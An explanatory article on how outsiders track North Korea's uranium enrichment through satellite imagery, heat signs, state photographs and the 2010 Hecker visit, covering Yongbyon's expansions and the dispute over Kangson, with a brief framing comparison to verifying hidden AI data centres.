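# Monitoring North Korea's uranium enrichment from outside: satellite imagery, heat, trade records and the comparison with hidden AI data centres

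## What a uranium enrichment plant is and why it is hard to see from above

Uranium enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope whose atoms split readily enough to sustain a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of it, most power reactors need a few percent, and a bomb needs about 90 percent. North Korea enriches uranium at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) judges that it also does so at Kangson, near Pyongyang. The IAEA, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, has had no inspectors in the country since April 2009. Since then, outsiders have pieced together what they know of the programme from satellite images, traces of heat, trade records, defectors, intelligence, photographs in North Korean state media, and one visit in November 2010 by three Americans, including Siegfried Hecker, a former director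 of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Anyone checking an international agreement on artificial intelligence could face the same kind of task, looking for an undeclared data centre instead of a centrifuge hall.

### Centrifuges, cascades and separative work

Uranium-235 and the much more common uranium-238 behave alike in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by weight, which differs by little more than one percent. A gas centrifuge does this in a fast-spinning cylinder called the rotor. Operators first turn the uranium into uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which becomes a gas when gently warmed, and feed the gas into the rotor. *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* (Habib, 2007) gives a rotor wall speed of 500 metres a second for the P-2, the Pakistani copy of a European machine and the likely model for North Korea's centrifuges. The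 rotation presses the heavier molecules harder against the wall and leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. A slow circulation along the rotor carries the richer gas to one end and the poorer gas to the other, where small scoops remove the two streams.

Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and Scott Kemp, writing in Physics Today (2008), put the separation factor of a single centrifuge at 1.2 to 1.5, meaning that the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the enriched stream is 1.2 to 1.5 times the ratio in the waste stream. Each centrifuge also passes only milligrams of gas a second. Engineers therefore pipe many centrifuges together into a cascade. Machines side by side handle more gas, and each stage in the series further enriches what the previous stage produced. Thirty to forty stages are enough to reach the level used in weapons. Gaseous diffusion, the older method, has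 a separation factor of at most 1.004, and its plants needed hundreds or thousands of large compressors.

The separative work unit (SWU) measures how much sorting a machine or a plant does. It combines the quantity of material with how far the plant has separated the two isotopes, so although engineers count it in kilograms, it is not a weight of uranium or an amount of energy. A centrifuge's capacity, in SWU per year, rises in proportion to the rotor's length and, in practice, with roughly the square of its wall speed. The strength and density of the rotor material limit that speed. Much of the argument over North Korean output is therefore about whether the rotors are steel or aluminium. Even photographs taken inside the plant don't show which, because a casing covers each rotor.

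Low-enriched uranium (LEU) for civil use contains about 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, according to exportcontrols.info's *What is a Gas Centrifuge?*. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) begins at 20 percent, the threshold the IAEA (2025) uses in its reports. The same machines can make both. A centrifuge holds only a few grams of gas, and operators can flush it in less than an hour. Wood, Glaser and Kemp explain in Physics Today that operators can feed LEU back into a cascade and begin turning it into weapons material within days. They can also re-pipe the machines into a longer, narrower cascade, which takes more time to set up but is more efficient. Operators can make either change without altering the outside of the building.

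### Why so little shows from outside

A centrifuge plant is hard to identify from above largely because it needs little floor space or power. Habib estimates that about 1,000 P-2 centrifuges could make 25 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium a year, roughly enough for one bomb, using 200 kilowatts of power and 500 square metres of floor, the area of two tennis courts. The building can look like any other industrial hall. According to Physics Today, a centrifuge plant typically uses 160 watts per square metre, about the same as a food-services business, while a gaseous-diffusion plant uses 10,000. Habib's figures work out to about 400 watts per square metre, still a small fraction of what a diffusion plant uses.

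Wood, Glaser and Kemp concluded in 2008 that, because of this low consumption, infrared imaging could not detect a centrifuge plant at all. That has proved too strong for buildings analysts are already watching, since 38 North's *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021* treats melting snow on the plant's roof as one sign of operation. The conclusion holds up better for a search across a whole country, where many ordinary factories have warm roofs.

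Hardly any uranium escapes either, because the gas in the pipes is below atmospheric pressure and a leak draws air in. Wood, Glaser and Kemp judged the remaining traces undetectable beyond a few kilometres, so air sampling is useful only to someone who already knows roughly where to sample. Habib calculated that a magnetic sensor could detect the electromagnetic field of 1,000 unshielded centrifuge motors from one or two kilometres away. An aluminium motor casing 10 millimetres thick would cut that range to between 70 and 150 metres, and one 50 millimetres thick would cut it to less than ten metres.

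Analysts also learn little from traffic at the gate. Steel cylinders of UF6 have to arrive and leave, but 38 North estimated that the whole Yongbyon plant, as it stood in 2021, would take in only 20 to 30 cylinders a year at full capacity if they were the size North Korea most likely uses, or three to five of a larger type. Analysts have never reported seeing one move. The plant may have run below capacity, the operators may have concealed the cylinders, or the deliveries may have happened between satellite passes.

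A reactor is far easier to monitor because it has to shed much more heat. *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) gives a design power of 100 megawatts of heat for the light-water reactor then under construction at Yongbyon, of which about 30 percent would become electricity. The other 70 megawatts or so have to go into the river or the air. Two thousand P-2 centrifuges, at Habib's figure of 200 watts each, draw 0.4 megawatts.

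The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) describes the operation of North Korea's reactors in more detail than that of its centrifuge plant at Yongbyon. Agency staff observed a strong flow of cooling water from the light-water reactor from October 2023. When the weather turned cold that December, they saw steam over the outflow and melted ice in the river, and concluded that the reactor had achieved a sustained chain reaction. At the older 5-megawatt reactor, which makes plutonium, they counted eleven short shutdowns and one of up to 26 days over the reporting year. The entry on the centrifuge plant's operation is a single sentence, which mentions "indications" that the plant continued to operate but does not specify them.

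Diffusion plants would have been much easier to see from above. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using commercial imaging satellites to detect the operation of plutonium-production reactors*, used declassified spy-satellite pictures to show that analysts could spot vapour plumes from large cooling towers in commercial images of one-metre resolution. They also found that coarse thermal images from the Landsat-5 satellite could show the hot roofs of large diffusion plants, and they hoped that such images could help to verify a ban on making bomb material. The spread of the centrifuge made that idea much less useful for monitoring uranium enrichment.

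Outsiders have therefore tended to learn of centrifuge plants from human sources. In 2002 an opposition group revealed the location of Iran's Natanz plant, after the country's centrifuge programme had run in secret for more than 15 years. Satellite images are more useful once the location is known. Habib cites the plant at Kahuta in Pakistan, where images at one-metre resolution show the production areas clearly enough for analysts to estimate the plant's scale.

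### The inspectors' departure and the visit of 2010

IAEA inspectors have been stationed at Yongbyon twice, from November 1994 to December 2002 and from July 2007 to April 2009. Both times, they were there to check that facilities in the plutonium programme stayed shut. On each of Hecker's six earlier trips to the country, North Korean officials denied having any enrichment programme, and in the summer of 2008 Wood, Glaser and Kemp wrote in Physics Today that no evidence of a North Korean enrichment plant had emerged. The government expelled the inspectors in April 2009, and officials later told Hecker that construction of the enrichment plant began that same month.

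On 12 November 2010, North Korean officials showed the plant to Hecker and two Stanford colleagues, John Lewis and Robert Carlin. Hecker had walked through the same building in February 2008, when it was part of a disabled production line for reactor fuel. From an upstairs observation area, the visitors looked down into two halls, each about 50 metres long and 12 to 15 metres wide. Three double lines of centrifuges ran the length of each hall. Hecker, who had expected North Korea to have a few small cascades, called the sight "stunning".

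The visitors could not take photographs, and their guides hurried them through. They saw the halls and more than a thousand centrifuges, with casings about 20 centimetres across and 1.8 metres high. Under persistent questioning, the chief process engineer told them that the plant had 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades, a total capacity of 8,000 SWU a year, and a product enriched to 3.5 percent on average. That is 4 SWU a year for each machine. He denied that the centrifuges were P-1s, the earlier Pakistani model with aluminium rotors, and when pressed he said that the rotors contained iron. Hecker inferred that they were most likely P-2s, which have rotors of maraging steel, a very strong alloy. He estimated that the plant could make up to two tonnes of LEU a year or, with the cascades rearranged, up to 40 kilograms of HEU.

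It is less certain that the machines were turning that day. Hecker had no means of checking, and he noted that cascades of that size usually take much longer to bring into full operation than the North Koreans claimed to have needed. Eleven years after the visit, 38 North gave a weaker reason for doubt, suggesting that the hosts had chosen the word "operational" carefully and that it need not have meant "operating". That is hard to reconcile with Hecker's account, in which he asked directly whether the plant was operating at that moment and was told emphatically that it was.

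The tour became the baseline for remote estimates because no foreign visitor has since published a first-hand description of a North Korean enrichment plant. It linked a building whose outline anyone can measure from orbit to a number of machines and a stated output, so analysts who find a new hall can scale up from those figures. Any error in the original figures carries over to the new estimates. Albright and Brannan (2011) acknowledged this weakness within weeks of the visit, making their assessment in *Disabling North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Program* conditional on the truth of what the hosts had told Hecker. Carlin and Hecker were blunter in 2024, writing in 38 North's *A Closer Look at North Korea's Enrichment Capabilities and What It Means* that all estimates of the country's capacity rest on their figure of 4 SWU per machine and are too high by a factor of four if the rotors were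 in fact aluminium.

The engineer's number has some support. It is close to the 5 SWU that Habib lists for the P-2, and a plant of 8,000 SWU would match the fuel needs of the reactor that North Korea was building next to its old one. The match with the reactor is weaker evidence than it might seem, because a host who wanted the plant to pass as civilian would have picked a figure that suited the reactor.

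The visit also showed how badly observation from above can fail. A commercial satellite image from September 2010 shows the new 120-metre hall, with its bright blue roof, in the middle of the country's most closely watched nuclear site, yet the plant had gone undetected. Hecker left most worried that another plant of equal or greater capacity, set up to make HEU, existed elsewhere, where it would be at least as hard to find.

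### Who watches, and with what

The IAEA still reports on North Korea every year, and its director general, Rafael Grossi, also updates the agency's board in statements. Its staff work from published material and commercial satellite images, which are bought with extra contributions from member states. They also have North Korea's past declarations about the buildings at Yongbyon, though these never covered the enrichment plant. In August 2026 the agency identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon by comparing state media photographs of a June visit with satellite images of a new two-storey building, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says*. The agency said it could not confirm the exact number of centrifuges in each cascade, their performance or how much of the time they ran (Financial News, 2026).

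American and South Korean intelligence services presumably have far more information, including classified imagery and reports from human sources, but they publish their conclusions without the evidence. South Korea's spy agency believes that the North runs several enrichment facilities, as The Express Tribune (2026) reported. The country's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, said in 2025 that there were four, all running every day, a claim repeated in ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). Outsiders have no way to check the count. 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* warns that officials who pass tips to the press may have political reasons to stress the worst case, and that they seldom say how confident their analysts are. Defectors' memories of a site can also be years out of date.

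Most of the detailed public work comes from a handful of research groups and one news organisation. 38 North, a website on North Korea, publishes building-by-building studies of satellite images. Beyond Parallel, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, does similar work. The Institute for Science and International Security, headed by David Albright, combines imagery with long-running research on smuggling and procurement. It also studies plutonium production, where steam is a useful clue. Its *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025) links steam generation to the stages of extracting plutonium from spent fuel. At the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California, Jeffrey Lewis and colleagues specialise in working out where published photographs were taken. Carlin and Hecker also held posts at Middlebury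 when they wrote their 2024 assessment. VERTIC, a verification research centre in London, concluded that the plant shown in the June 2026 photographs is at Yongbyon and estimated the country's total capacity, including the new plant, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026).

NK Pro, the subscription service of the news site NK News, can combine its imagery with databases of trade, shipping and state media reports, and it sometimes reports developments before the IAEA does. Grossi told the IAEA board on 18 November 2026 that North Korea had been extending its original Yongbyon plant since mid-September. Zwirko (2026) pointed out in *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site* that NK Pro had reported the work in September.

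These groups use many of the same commercial images and state photographs, and they read one another's work. In its study of the new Yongbyon building, for instance, Beyond Parallel quoted Grossi's comparison of the building with Kangson. Their estimates of output rely on the figure of 4 SWU that one engineer gave Hecker in 2010. When two groups arrive at a similar figure for North Korea's uranium, they have often made the same assumption. Disagreement between them can be more informative, because it shows where the images did not settle a judgement. The longest-running disagreement is over Kangson, which 38 North's analysts and Lewis interpret in opposite ways.

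## Following construction at Yongbyon by satellite, 2010 to 2026

Analysts disagree less about Yongbyon than about Kangson. Hecker's party visited Yongbyon's first enrichment plant in 2010, and state media have since published photographs that researchers attribute to both of the site's plants. Researchers can therefore check some of their inferences from satellite images against evidence from inside the buildings. For the periods in between, they have had to rely on what is visible from outside. North Korea has built or extended enrichment plants at Yongbyon five times since 2009. Outsiders missed the first project completely but reported the latest within about two weeks.

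### From repeated images to a floor plan

Analysts follow construction mainly by change detection, which means comparing images of one place taken over months or years and looking for what is new, such as cleared trees, a row of holes or pipes stacked against a wall. Each change happened some time between the last image without it and the first image with it, so different groups can date the same event differently. Beyond Parallel's *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon* puts the start of work on the second plant in mid-December 2024, although one of its own images, dated 9 December, already shows the site under construction. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* dates the start from the 9 December image. Planet Labs, which photographs most of the Earth's land every day, though in less detail than some rivals, has made such date ranges much narrower.

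Each pixel covers a known length of ground, so an analyst can measure a roof by counting the pixels across it. For the second plant, 38 North got 120 by 47 metres and Beyond Parallel got 120 by 48. The published widths for the main building at Kangson vary more. They are 47, 50 and 52 metres, and the last two both come from Beyond Parallel, a year apart.

Neither step shows what is inside, so analysts depend on images taken after the builders have marked out the rooms and before the roof hides them. One such image gives the floor plan, including the length of the main hall and the position of any small rooms. This interval can be very short. At the second plant, the frame and roof trusses were up by 30 March 2025, and the central hall had its roof by 10 April. Satellite companies keep their images, so an analyst who takes an interest in a building months later can still search the archive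 for one from the right day.

Analysts interpret a floor plan mostly by comparing it with buildings whose purpose they think they know. Each identification at Yongbyon has therefore relied on earlier ones, going back to a first that came from an in-person visit.

### The conversion that nobody noticed, 2009 to 2010

North Korea built its first plant inside an existing building, where monitoring construction by satellite works worst. Building 4 of the fuel fabrication plant had made metal fuel rods for the old reactor. Milonopoulos, Hecker and Carlin reviewed the imagery a year after the visit. In *North Korea from 30,000 feet* (2012), they reported that on 3 June 2009 the building still looked as it had when the inspectors left in April. Hecker's hosts had said that construction began in April, so any work in the first weeks took place indoors. Images in 38 North's history of the plant show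 the renovation under way by November 2009. Because the workers built under existing roofs, no satellite recorded the layout.

In satellite images, Building 4 was one of several buildings being renovated. Milonopoulos and colleagues marked others at the fuel plant that North Korea had refitted or built between June 2009 and November 2011. They could not be certain what most of them contained, and they believed one was for recreation. Someone studying Building 4's blue roof before November 2010 would have had no particular reason to suspect that there were centrifuges under it.

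The light-water reactor at the same complex was easier to spot than the enrichment plant. Its builders dug a large pit in open ground, on the site of a demolished cooling tower that arms-control specialists already knew well. The chief engineer told Hecker that work had begun on 31 July 2010, and a public satellite image of the construction appeared about three months later, on 4 November. By then the enrichment plant had been under construction for about nineteen months, and the world learned of it only because North Korea chose to show it.

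Milonopoulos and colleagues also used the old images to argue that North Korea must have had an undisclosed pilot plant somewhere else. In a letter of 4 September 2009, North Korea told the UN Security Council that its experimental enrichment had succeeded. They argued that this could not have happened in Building 4, which was untouched on the outside three months before the letter and needed gutting and a new air-conditioning system before it could hold centrifuges. The dates are solid, but the argument also depends on the letter being true. Hecker's surprise at how quickly his hosts had got 2,000 machines running gives it some support, since engineers who had practised elsewhere would have been faster.

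After the visit, analysts knew which building to watch and began to follow its neighbours too. 38 North traced the renovation of the old uranium metal building in 2011 and 2012, when it gained offices, a new roof and a main entrance facing the enrichment halls. It already had a smokestack and a system for cleaning exhaust gases, so it would suit work with toxic UF6. Possible temporary power units appeared nearby in 2014, and workers moved them in stages as they renovated another support building. A small building went up in late 2016 and 2017, but no one worked out what it was for.

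38 North compared images from August 2009 and June 2021 and found no substantial renovation of the buildings that handle the first stage of conversion. Some change was expected, because a plant that makes its own UF6 needs space for extra chemical steps, and the chief process engineer told Hecker that the equipment was already in place. The equipment may have fitted into existing space, or it may be in a building that analysts have assigned to another purpose.

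### The second hall and the extension of 2021

In 2013 North Korea built a second hall alongside the first, this time as new construction. Albright and Avagyan (2013) reported it on 7 August in *Recent Doubling of Floor Space at North Korean Gas Centrifuge Plant*, and used archive images to date the start of work to about March. That was shortly before the government announced that it would be "readjusting and restarting" its facilities at Yongbyon, including the enrichment plant. They suspected that the announcement was an indirect way of revealing the construction, and that everyone had missed the hint.

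The hall already had a roof when Albright and Avagyan wrote, but a Google Earth image from 10 June showed it without one. Inside were three spaces in a row, each 15 metres wide: a hall 93 metres long and two smaller rooms of 18 and 9 metres. Albright and Avagyan thought the centrifuges would go in the long hall. They inferred that North Korea could double the number of centrifuges it had declared in 2010, but presented this only as what the space would allow. Analysts cannot tell from an empty hall under construction how many machines will be installed, or when.

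From the same image, 38 North thought the second hall might hold fewer centrifuges than the first, or hold them in a different arrangement. It took the first hall to be 120 metres long, while the second had only 93 metres for centrifuges. By 2025 Jeffrey Lewis and Sam Lair, both then at Middlebury, had newly published state photographs to work with, and they gave 93 metres as the inner length of both halls, which would remove the discrepancy.

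Estimates of the second hall's floor area differ, even though analysts have watched the building for years. Albright and Avagyan measured it at 120 by 15 metres, or 1,800 square metres. Lewis, Pollack and Schmerler (2021), in *Yongbyon Enrichment Plant*, used 120 by 17 metres, or 2,040 square metres. Lair (2026), in *Keeping up with the Kangs*, a post written with Lewis and John Ford, counts only the space for centrifuges, 93 by 14 metres, or 1,302 square metres. Most of the spread comes from what each estimate includes, but some differences are harder to explain. Lewis and Lair gave the first hall 1,116 square metres in 2025, while Lair's 2026 table gives it 1,488, a third more. These differences carry over into any estimate of centrifuge numbers based on floor area.

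Analysts noticed the next extension much sooner. On 1 September 2021 a satellite image showed cleared trees, levelled ground and an excavator beside the plant. By 14 September workers had built a wall around the area, started a foundation and taken panels off the side of the enrichment building. Lewis and colleagues published their analysis the same day. They had no floor plan yet, but the missing panels left an opening between the old hall and the new space, which suggested that the two would work as one. The sequence also resembled the one in images of the 2013 construction.

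Lewis and colleagues also noticed that all six of the existing plant's cooling units were gone. 38 North's analysts had spotted changes to this equipment earlier in the summer, and their history of the plant describes some units as temporarily removed for maintenance. Lewis and colleagues thought the units had been removed as part of an overhaul to prepare for more centrifuges, which would need more cooling. The new foundation makes this the better explanation, although maintenance was a reasonable guess in July, when nothing was yet under construction.

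Lewis and colleagues estimated that the extension measured 50 by 20 metres and held 1,000 centrifuges, assuming one per square metre, which by their figures was roughly the density of the 2010 hall. Lair, who dates the extension's completion to 15 May 2022, now estimates 50 by 22 metres and 1,968 centrifuges. The earlier satellite measurement of the floor area was within ten percent of Lair's, but the assumed centrifuge density was too low by nearly a factor of two, and analysts needed photographs from inside North Korean plants to revise it.

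### The second plant

The largest project began on the site of a small support compound, about 1,800 metres north of the existing halls and 480 metres from the Radiochemical Laboratory, where North Korea separates plutonium. 38 North's image of 9 December 2024 shows two groups of holes in a grid, with an old single-storey building between them. The purpose of the holes was not yet clear. By late January workers had demolished the old building, and it was clear that the holes were foundations for the pillars of one large structure. Workers were also building a security wall around it, which Beyond Parallel later measured at about 603 metres long, with one entrance.

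The frame was complete by 30 March 2025, and the open roof showed a large central hall with smaller rooms along both sides and at the ends. 38 North judged the building externally complete from an image taken on 26 May. Korea Daily's *North Korea may be expanding uranium enrichment, international atomic watchdog warns* reports that the IAEA also gives May. Beyond Parallel gives early June, based on an image taken on 6 June.

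Grossi was the first to announce the discovery publicly, on 9 June 2025, six months after the first holes appeared. He told the IAEA board that the new building had "dimensions and features" similar to Kangson's, but the agency released no images. Lewis and Lair published coordinates the next day, since his description matched a site near Yongbyon where they had already been monitoring construction.

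Lewis and Lair measured the central hall at about 95 by 24 metres and compared it with Kangson and with Kahuta in Pakistan. A 2002 image of Kangson shows a similar layout under construction. Kahuta's original enrichment halls are 93 metres long, like those in the older Yongbyon plant. Kahuta's director, A. Q. Khan, had supplied North Korea with P-2 centrifuges in exchange for missiles, so the similar hall lengths could come from a shared design. The comparison with Kahuta is valuable because it does not depend on one's view of Kangson. Many factories have a hall of about that size, so the length alone would mean little.

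38 North inferred from the pillars that the building would probably have a suspended floor, which would shield fast-spinning centrifuges from vibration. It also noted that the new building did not look much like the older plant nearby. Beyond Parallel warned against naming the purpose of any North Korean site before someone had inspected it. It cited Kumchang-ni, an underground complex that the United States had suspected of being nuclear until an inspection in 1999 found otherwise. The case for enrichment was good at this stage, but it rested almost entirely on what the building resembled.

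Over the following year, supporting structures were added around the main building. *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (Beyond Parallel, 2026) describes an image of 2 April 2026 that shows fuel storage tanks, cooling units, a probable standby generator building, offices and a vehicle shed. A line of pylons from the north supplies the site's regular power. Beyond Parallel inferred that workers were still fitting out the interior, because more than a dozen unidentified objects stood along the east side and at one corner of the main building, and vehicles and groups of people had come and gone during the previous four months. Grossi had said much the same a month earlier, adding that the power supply and cooling capacity also resembled Kangson's.

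The extra equipment strengthened the case, since a warehouse would not need so much cooling. But many kinds of factory would, and Beyond Parallel wrote in April that no official statement confirmed what the building was for. It also found the location puzzling, because the building is closer to the plutonium laboratory than to the workshops that support the existing centrifuges.

### How the IAEA matched the photographs to the building

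State media settled most of this in June 2026, when they published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking between rows of centrifuges at a newly opened plant. 38 North's *North Korea’s Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) dates the visit to 3 June. State media did not give the plant's location. Analysts often locate a North Korean photograph by its skyline or the neighbouring buildings, but these were taken indoors, so analysts had to identify the plant from its interior.

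The images from early 2025 showed the building's layout before the roof covered it, so the IAEA could compare that layout with the rooms in the photographs. Grossi told the board on 8 June that the plant's "interior structure and layout" was consistent with what the agency had observed of the new building, according to Davenport (2026), *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*. Within about a day of the photographs' release, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, had told the Associated Press that the plant was probably the new one at Yongbyon and appeared to have two levels, according to PBS's *North Korea unveils new facility to produce fuel for nuclear weapons*.

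The IAEA's report of 28 August went further than "consistent with" and identified the building as Yongbyon's second enrichment plant, Reuters reported. The identification relied on the same comparison between photographs and construction images. The photographs indicated cascades on both floors of the main building, which the agency judged could hold up to 28 of the kind shown.

The timing also supports the match. Kim visited two months after Beyond Parallel had seen signs of interior work and just over a year after the exterior was finished. Outsiders knew of no other large new building that looked like an enrichment plant and had reached that stage, but they could have missed one, as they did in 2010. The agreement between the photographs and the floor plan is stronger evidence, because an unknown plant would be unlikely to have the same interior.

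VERTIC separately reconstructed the interior from imagery and measurements and also arrived at 28 cascades on two floors, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC*. Lewis and Lair had listed 28 as the middle of three possibilities in June 2025, a year before anyone outside had seen the machines. Their match was partly luck, because they based their calculation on a single floor of 2,280 square metres. Analysts who agree on 28 cascades still differ by a factor of two on how many centrifuges are in them.

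### The L-shaped addition of 2026

North Korea began building at the original plant again in mid-September 2026. Zwirko (2026) reported the work on 29 September from Planet Labs images, in *North Korea expanding uranium enrichment facility at Yongbyon*. The IAEA judged the extension externally complete by late October, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). For some earlier projects, the first public report came much longer after work began.

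| Construction | Work began | First public report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plant | April 2009, by the hosts' account | November 2010, Hecker | about 19 months |
| Second hall | about March 2013 | 7 August 2013, Albright and Avagyan | about 5 months |
| Extension of 2021–22 | by 1 September 2021 | 14 September 2021, Lewis and colleagues | about 2 weeks |
| Second plant | by 9 December 2024 | 9 June 2025, Grossi | 6 months |
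| L-shaped addition | mid-September 2026 | 29 September 2026, Zwirko | about 2 weeks |

More frequent images probably explain part of the improvement since 2013, but the second plant, the biggest of these projects, still went unreported for six months. The two shortest delays are for extensions to a building that analysts had been watching for a decade, where any new wall attracts notice. The second plant was built on an unremarkable compound more than a kilometre away. The table records when people published their findings, which can be well after they noticed the construction. Lewis and Lair do not say how long they had been following the second plant before Grossi mentioned it.

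The purpose of the latest addition is still disputed. Lair and his co-authors think it will probably hold centrifuges. It is an L-shaped strip 8 to 10 metres wide, and its narrowness doesn't rule out that use. The annex that North Korea added at Kangson in 2024 is somewhat smaller and only 9 metres wide, but by their count it holds 12 cascades, or just under 2,000 centrifuges. They have a photograph of Kim standing in it.

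Their other main evidence comes from the weeks before the roof was finished. Planet images from mid-September show no small rooms inside the addition, and it still had no inner walls as the roof was going on. Offices would normally need inner walls. Lair concedes that the builders could add partitions later, under the roof, where satellite images would not show them.

The addition's location makes centrifuges seem less likely. The team used Hecker's recollections and photographs from Kim's visit in January 2025 to work out that the control rooms and support spaces lie behind the new walls. The addition even covers the old main entrance, which Hecker used in 2010. Lair calls this an awkward place for centrifuges and lists other possible uses: new equipment, an upgrade to the plant, storage or offices. The team doubts all of these. The existing control rooms seem adequate to them, and they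 struggle to think of an upgrade that would take up so much space without adding centrifuges.

The missing partitions are decent evidence against offices but hardly any against storage, because a storeroom also has an open floor. To rule out storage, the team has only its own judgement that the plant does not need a storeroom. Precedent gives the team stronger support, since analysts now believe that each of the earlier extensions, in 2013, in 2021–22 and at Kangson in 2024, holds centrifuges, and the Kangson annex is also an awkward space. "Probably" seems about the right word. New cooling equipment beside the addition would strengthen the case, since Lewis and colleagues expected the same of the 2021 extension, and a state photograph from inside could settle it.

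Lair's text is cautious about the addition, but his table of North Korea's enrichment plants already lists it with 12 cascades and a yearly output of 37 kilograms of HEU, about a tenth of the national total of 354 kilograms.

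## Kangson: how a suspected plant was found and argued over

At Kangson, about 17 years passed between the start of construction and the first public report, compared with at most about 19 months at Yongbyon. North Korea began the large, factory-like building in 2001, on farmland a kilometre from the expressway between Pyongyang and the port of Nampo, and hardly anyone outside government knew of it until 2018. Analysts then argued for six years over whether it contained centrifuges, mostly from the same satellite images. In September 2024 state media published photographs that persuaded many of them that it did, and the IAEA accepted this in November. Kangson is therefore a rare chance to check which outward signs of enrichment are reliable.

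### From a defector's tip to a building

*Revisiting Kangsong* (Albright, 2018) reports that a defector told the South Korean government about an enrichment plant near his workplace, but did not say that he had worked inside it. South Korea treated the tip as unconfirmed and had passed it to allied governments by about 2016. The United States may already have been watching the site. *Revealing Kangson, North Korea’s First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site*, published in The Diplomat, reports that US intelligence noticed the construction in 2007 and began to suspect a nuclear role in 2010. The building already had its walls and roof by January 2003.

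Albright made the name public in May 2018, spelling it Kangsong, despite objections from governments and without knowing exactly where the site was. Disarmament talks with North Korea were expected, and officials had told him that more than half of the nuclear sites known to intelligence agencies were outside Yongbyon. An agreement that covered only Yongbyon could leave much of the enrichment running. He also feared that someone would leak the site's existence without mentioning government experts' doubts about it. He thought the Washington Post did much the same on 30 June, when it described the plant as underground and mentioned none of the uncertainty. The Post spelled the name Kangson.

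The new spelling, Kangson, helped Jeffrey Lewis's team at the Middlebury Institute. Kangsong is a common place name in North Korea, and Gudbergsdottir recounts in an article for the institute that none of the Kangsongs on the team's map fitted. Kangson was the Japanese colonial name for Chollima, a steel town near the capital, and US intelligence often names sites after a nearby town. The team looked for large buildings around Chollima and used propaganda footage to work out which of them Kim Jong Un and his father had visited. One big walled building never appeared in the footage. The team bought detailed images of it, including one from April 2002 that showed it under construction.

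The Diplomat published the find on 13 July 2018 and reported that a US government source had confirmed the site was the one American intelligence called Kangson. The confirmation was good evidence that the team had the right building, but it included only a US assessment of what the building was for, without the evidence behind it. Other governments were less sure, and one told Albright that the building was not consistent with a centrifuge plant. The article nevertheless stated as fact that the site was North Korea's first covert enrichment facility. Lewis was more careful, telling the magazine in an interview that "we can't say whether it is, or is not, an enrichment plant".

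### The case for enrichment

Lewis considered the building, which measured about 110 by 50 metres, suitable for centrifuges and saw no obvious inconsistencies. The Diplomat estimated that if P-2 centrifuges filled a single floor, the building could produce a fifth more HEU than the enlarged plant at Yongbyon.

The timing also fitted, since the site was still empty fields in May 2001 and North Korea bought centrifuge parts by the thousand in 2002 and 2003. Albright wrote that, on the simplest interpretation, Kangson was the country's first production-scale plant, finished by about 2005. Specialists already had reason to expect such a plant because the work at Yongbyon had gone so quickly.

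The layout suggested the work was sensitive. A wall about a kilometre long enclosed the compound, which had a single road in, a checkpoint and a helicopter pad. Blocks of flats up to seven storeys high stood inside the wall, next to the main building, in a district where most people lived in simple houses. Albright thought the staff probably lived in these flats under close watch, which would suit a programme that North Korea denied having. The compound also had a mural and an obelisk of the kind that often commemorate a leader's visit, although state media had never reported a visit there.

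The last sign was heat from the main hall, whose roof was bare in eight winter images from 2017 and 2018 while snow covered the neighbouring roofs. Lewis also found the roof bare in early 2003 and thought the plant might have been running by then. That inference was weak because, as 38 North later pointed out, work on the interior was still going on in January 2003, so something other than centrifuges could have been warming the roof. The Diplomat claimed only that the heat suggested a significant military or industrial role.

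All of this fits an enrichment plant, but most of it would also fit a missile works or a factory for machine parts. Only the American source pointed specifically to uranium. At the time, Albright praised the team for finding a credible building but said the published case for enrichment relied mainly on an anonymous official.

### The case against

Three weeks after the announcement, Michael Madden set out his doubts in 38 North's *Much Ado About Kangson*. He based his argument more on how North Korea runs its weapons programmes than on the building itself. Special army brigades build the country's nuclear facilities, and two of them are based around Yongbyon. Madden thought that moving such a brigade to Nampo would have left distinct signs in satellite images and would have come up in interviews with defectors.

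He also found the site poorly guarded. There was no checkpoint at the turn-off from the highway or along the 1.4-kilometre access road, and the main gate looked like that of any factory. The Tae-sung Machine Factory, a missile plant two miles to the west, has outer checkpoints and a reinforced gate. At Yongbyon, the outermost posts are four to five miles from the enrichment halls. The army would need the highway to defend the capital, and the leadership might need it to escape. Madden doubted that planners would put a target for air strikes next to such a road, which foreigners also use. He concluded that the building was probably an extension of the missile factory, but admitted that he had no definitive proof.

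Madden's argument depends on North Korea following its usual habits, but a government that wants to hide a plant has a reason to break them, since a line of checkpoints would have drawn attention to the building. His account of the defences was also incomplete. Daily NK, a news site that covers North Korea, later counted four anti-aircraft bases near the compound, each with eight guns. The guns may protect the missile factory or Pyongyang itself, so they do not prove much either.

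In October 2018 Albright published a list of anomalies, although he still regarded the site as a reasonable candidate. The building seemed too tall. Its two rows of windows suggested at least two floors, which is unusual for a plant of the Pakistani type. One Western government judged it tall enough for two floors of centrifuges, and some intelligence analysts estimated that it had up to 12,000. Albright calculated that a single floor would hold about half as many. Centrifuge specialists thought that a country building its first plant would find two floors extremely difficult, and North Korea had larger buildings nearby if it needed the space.

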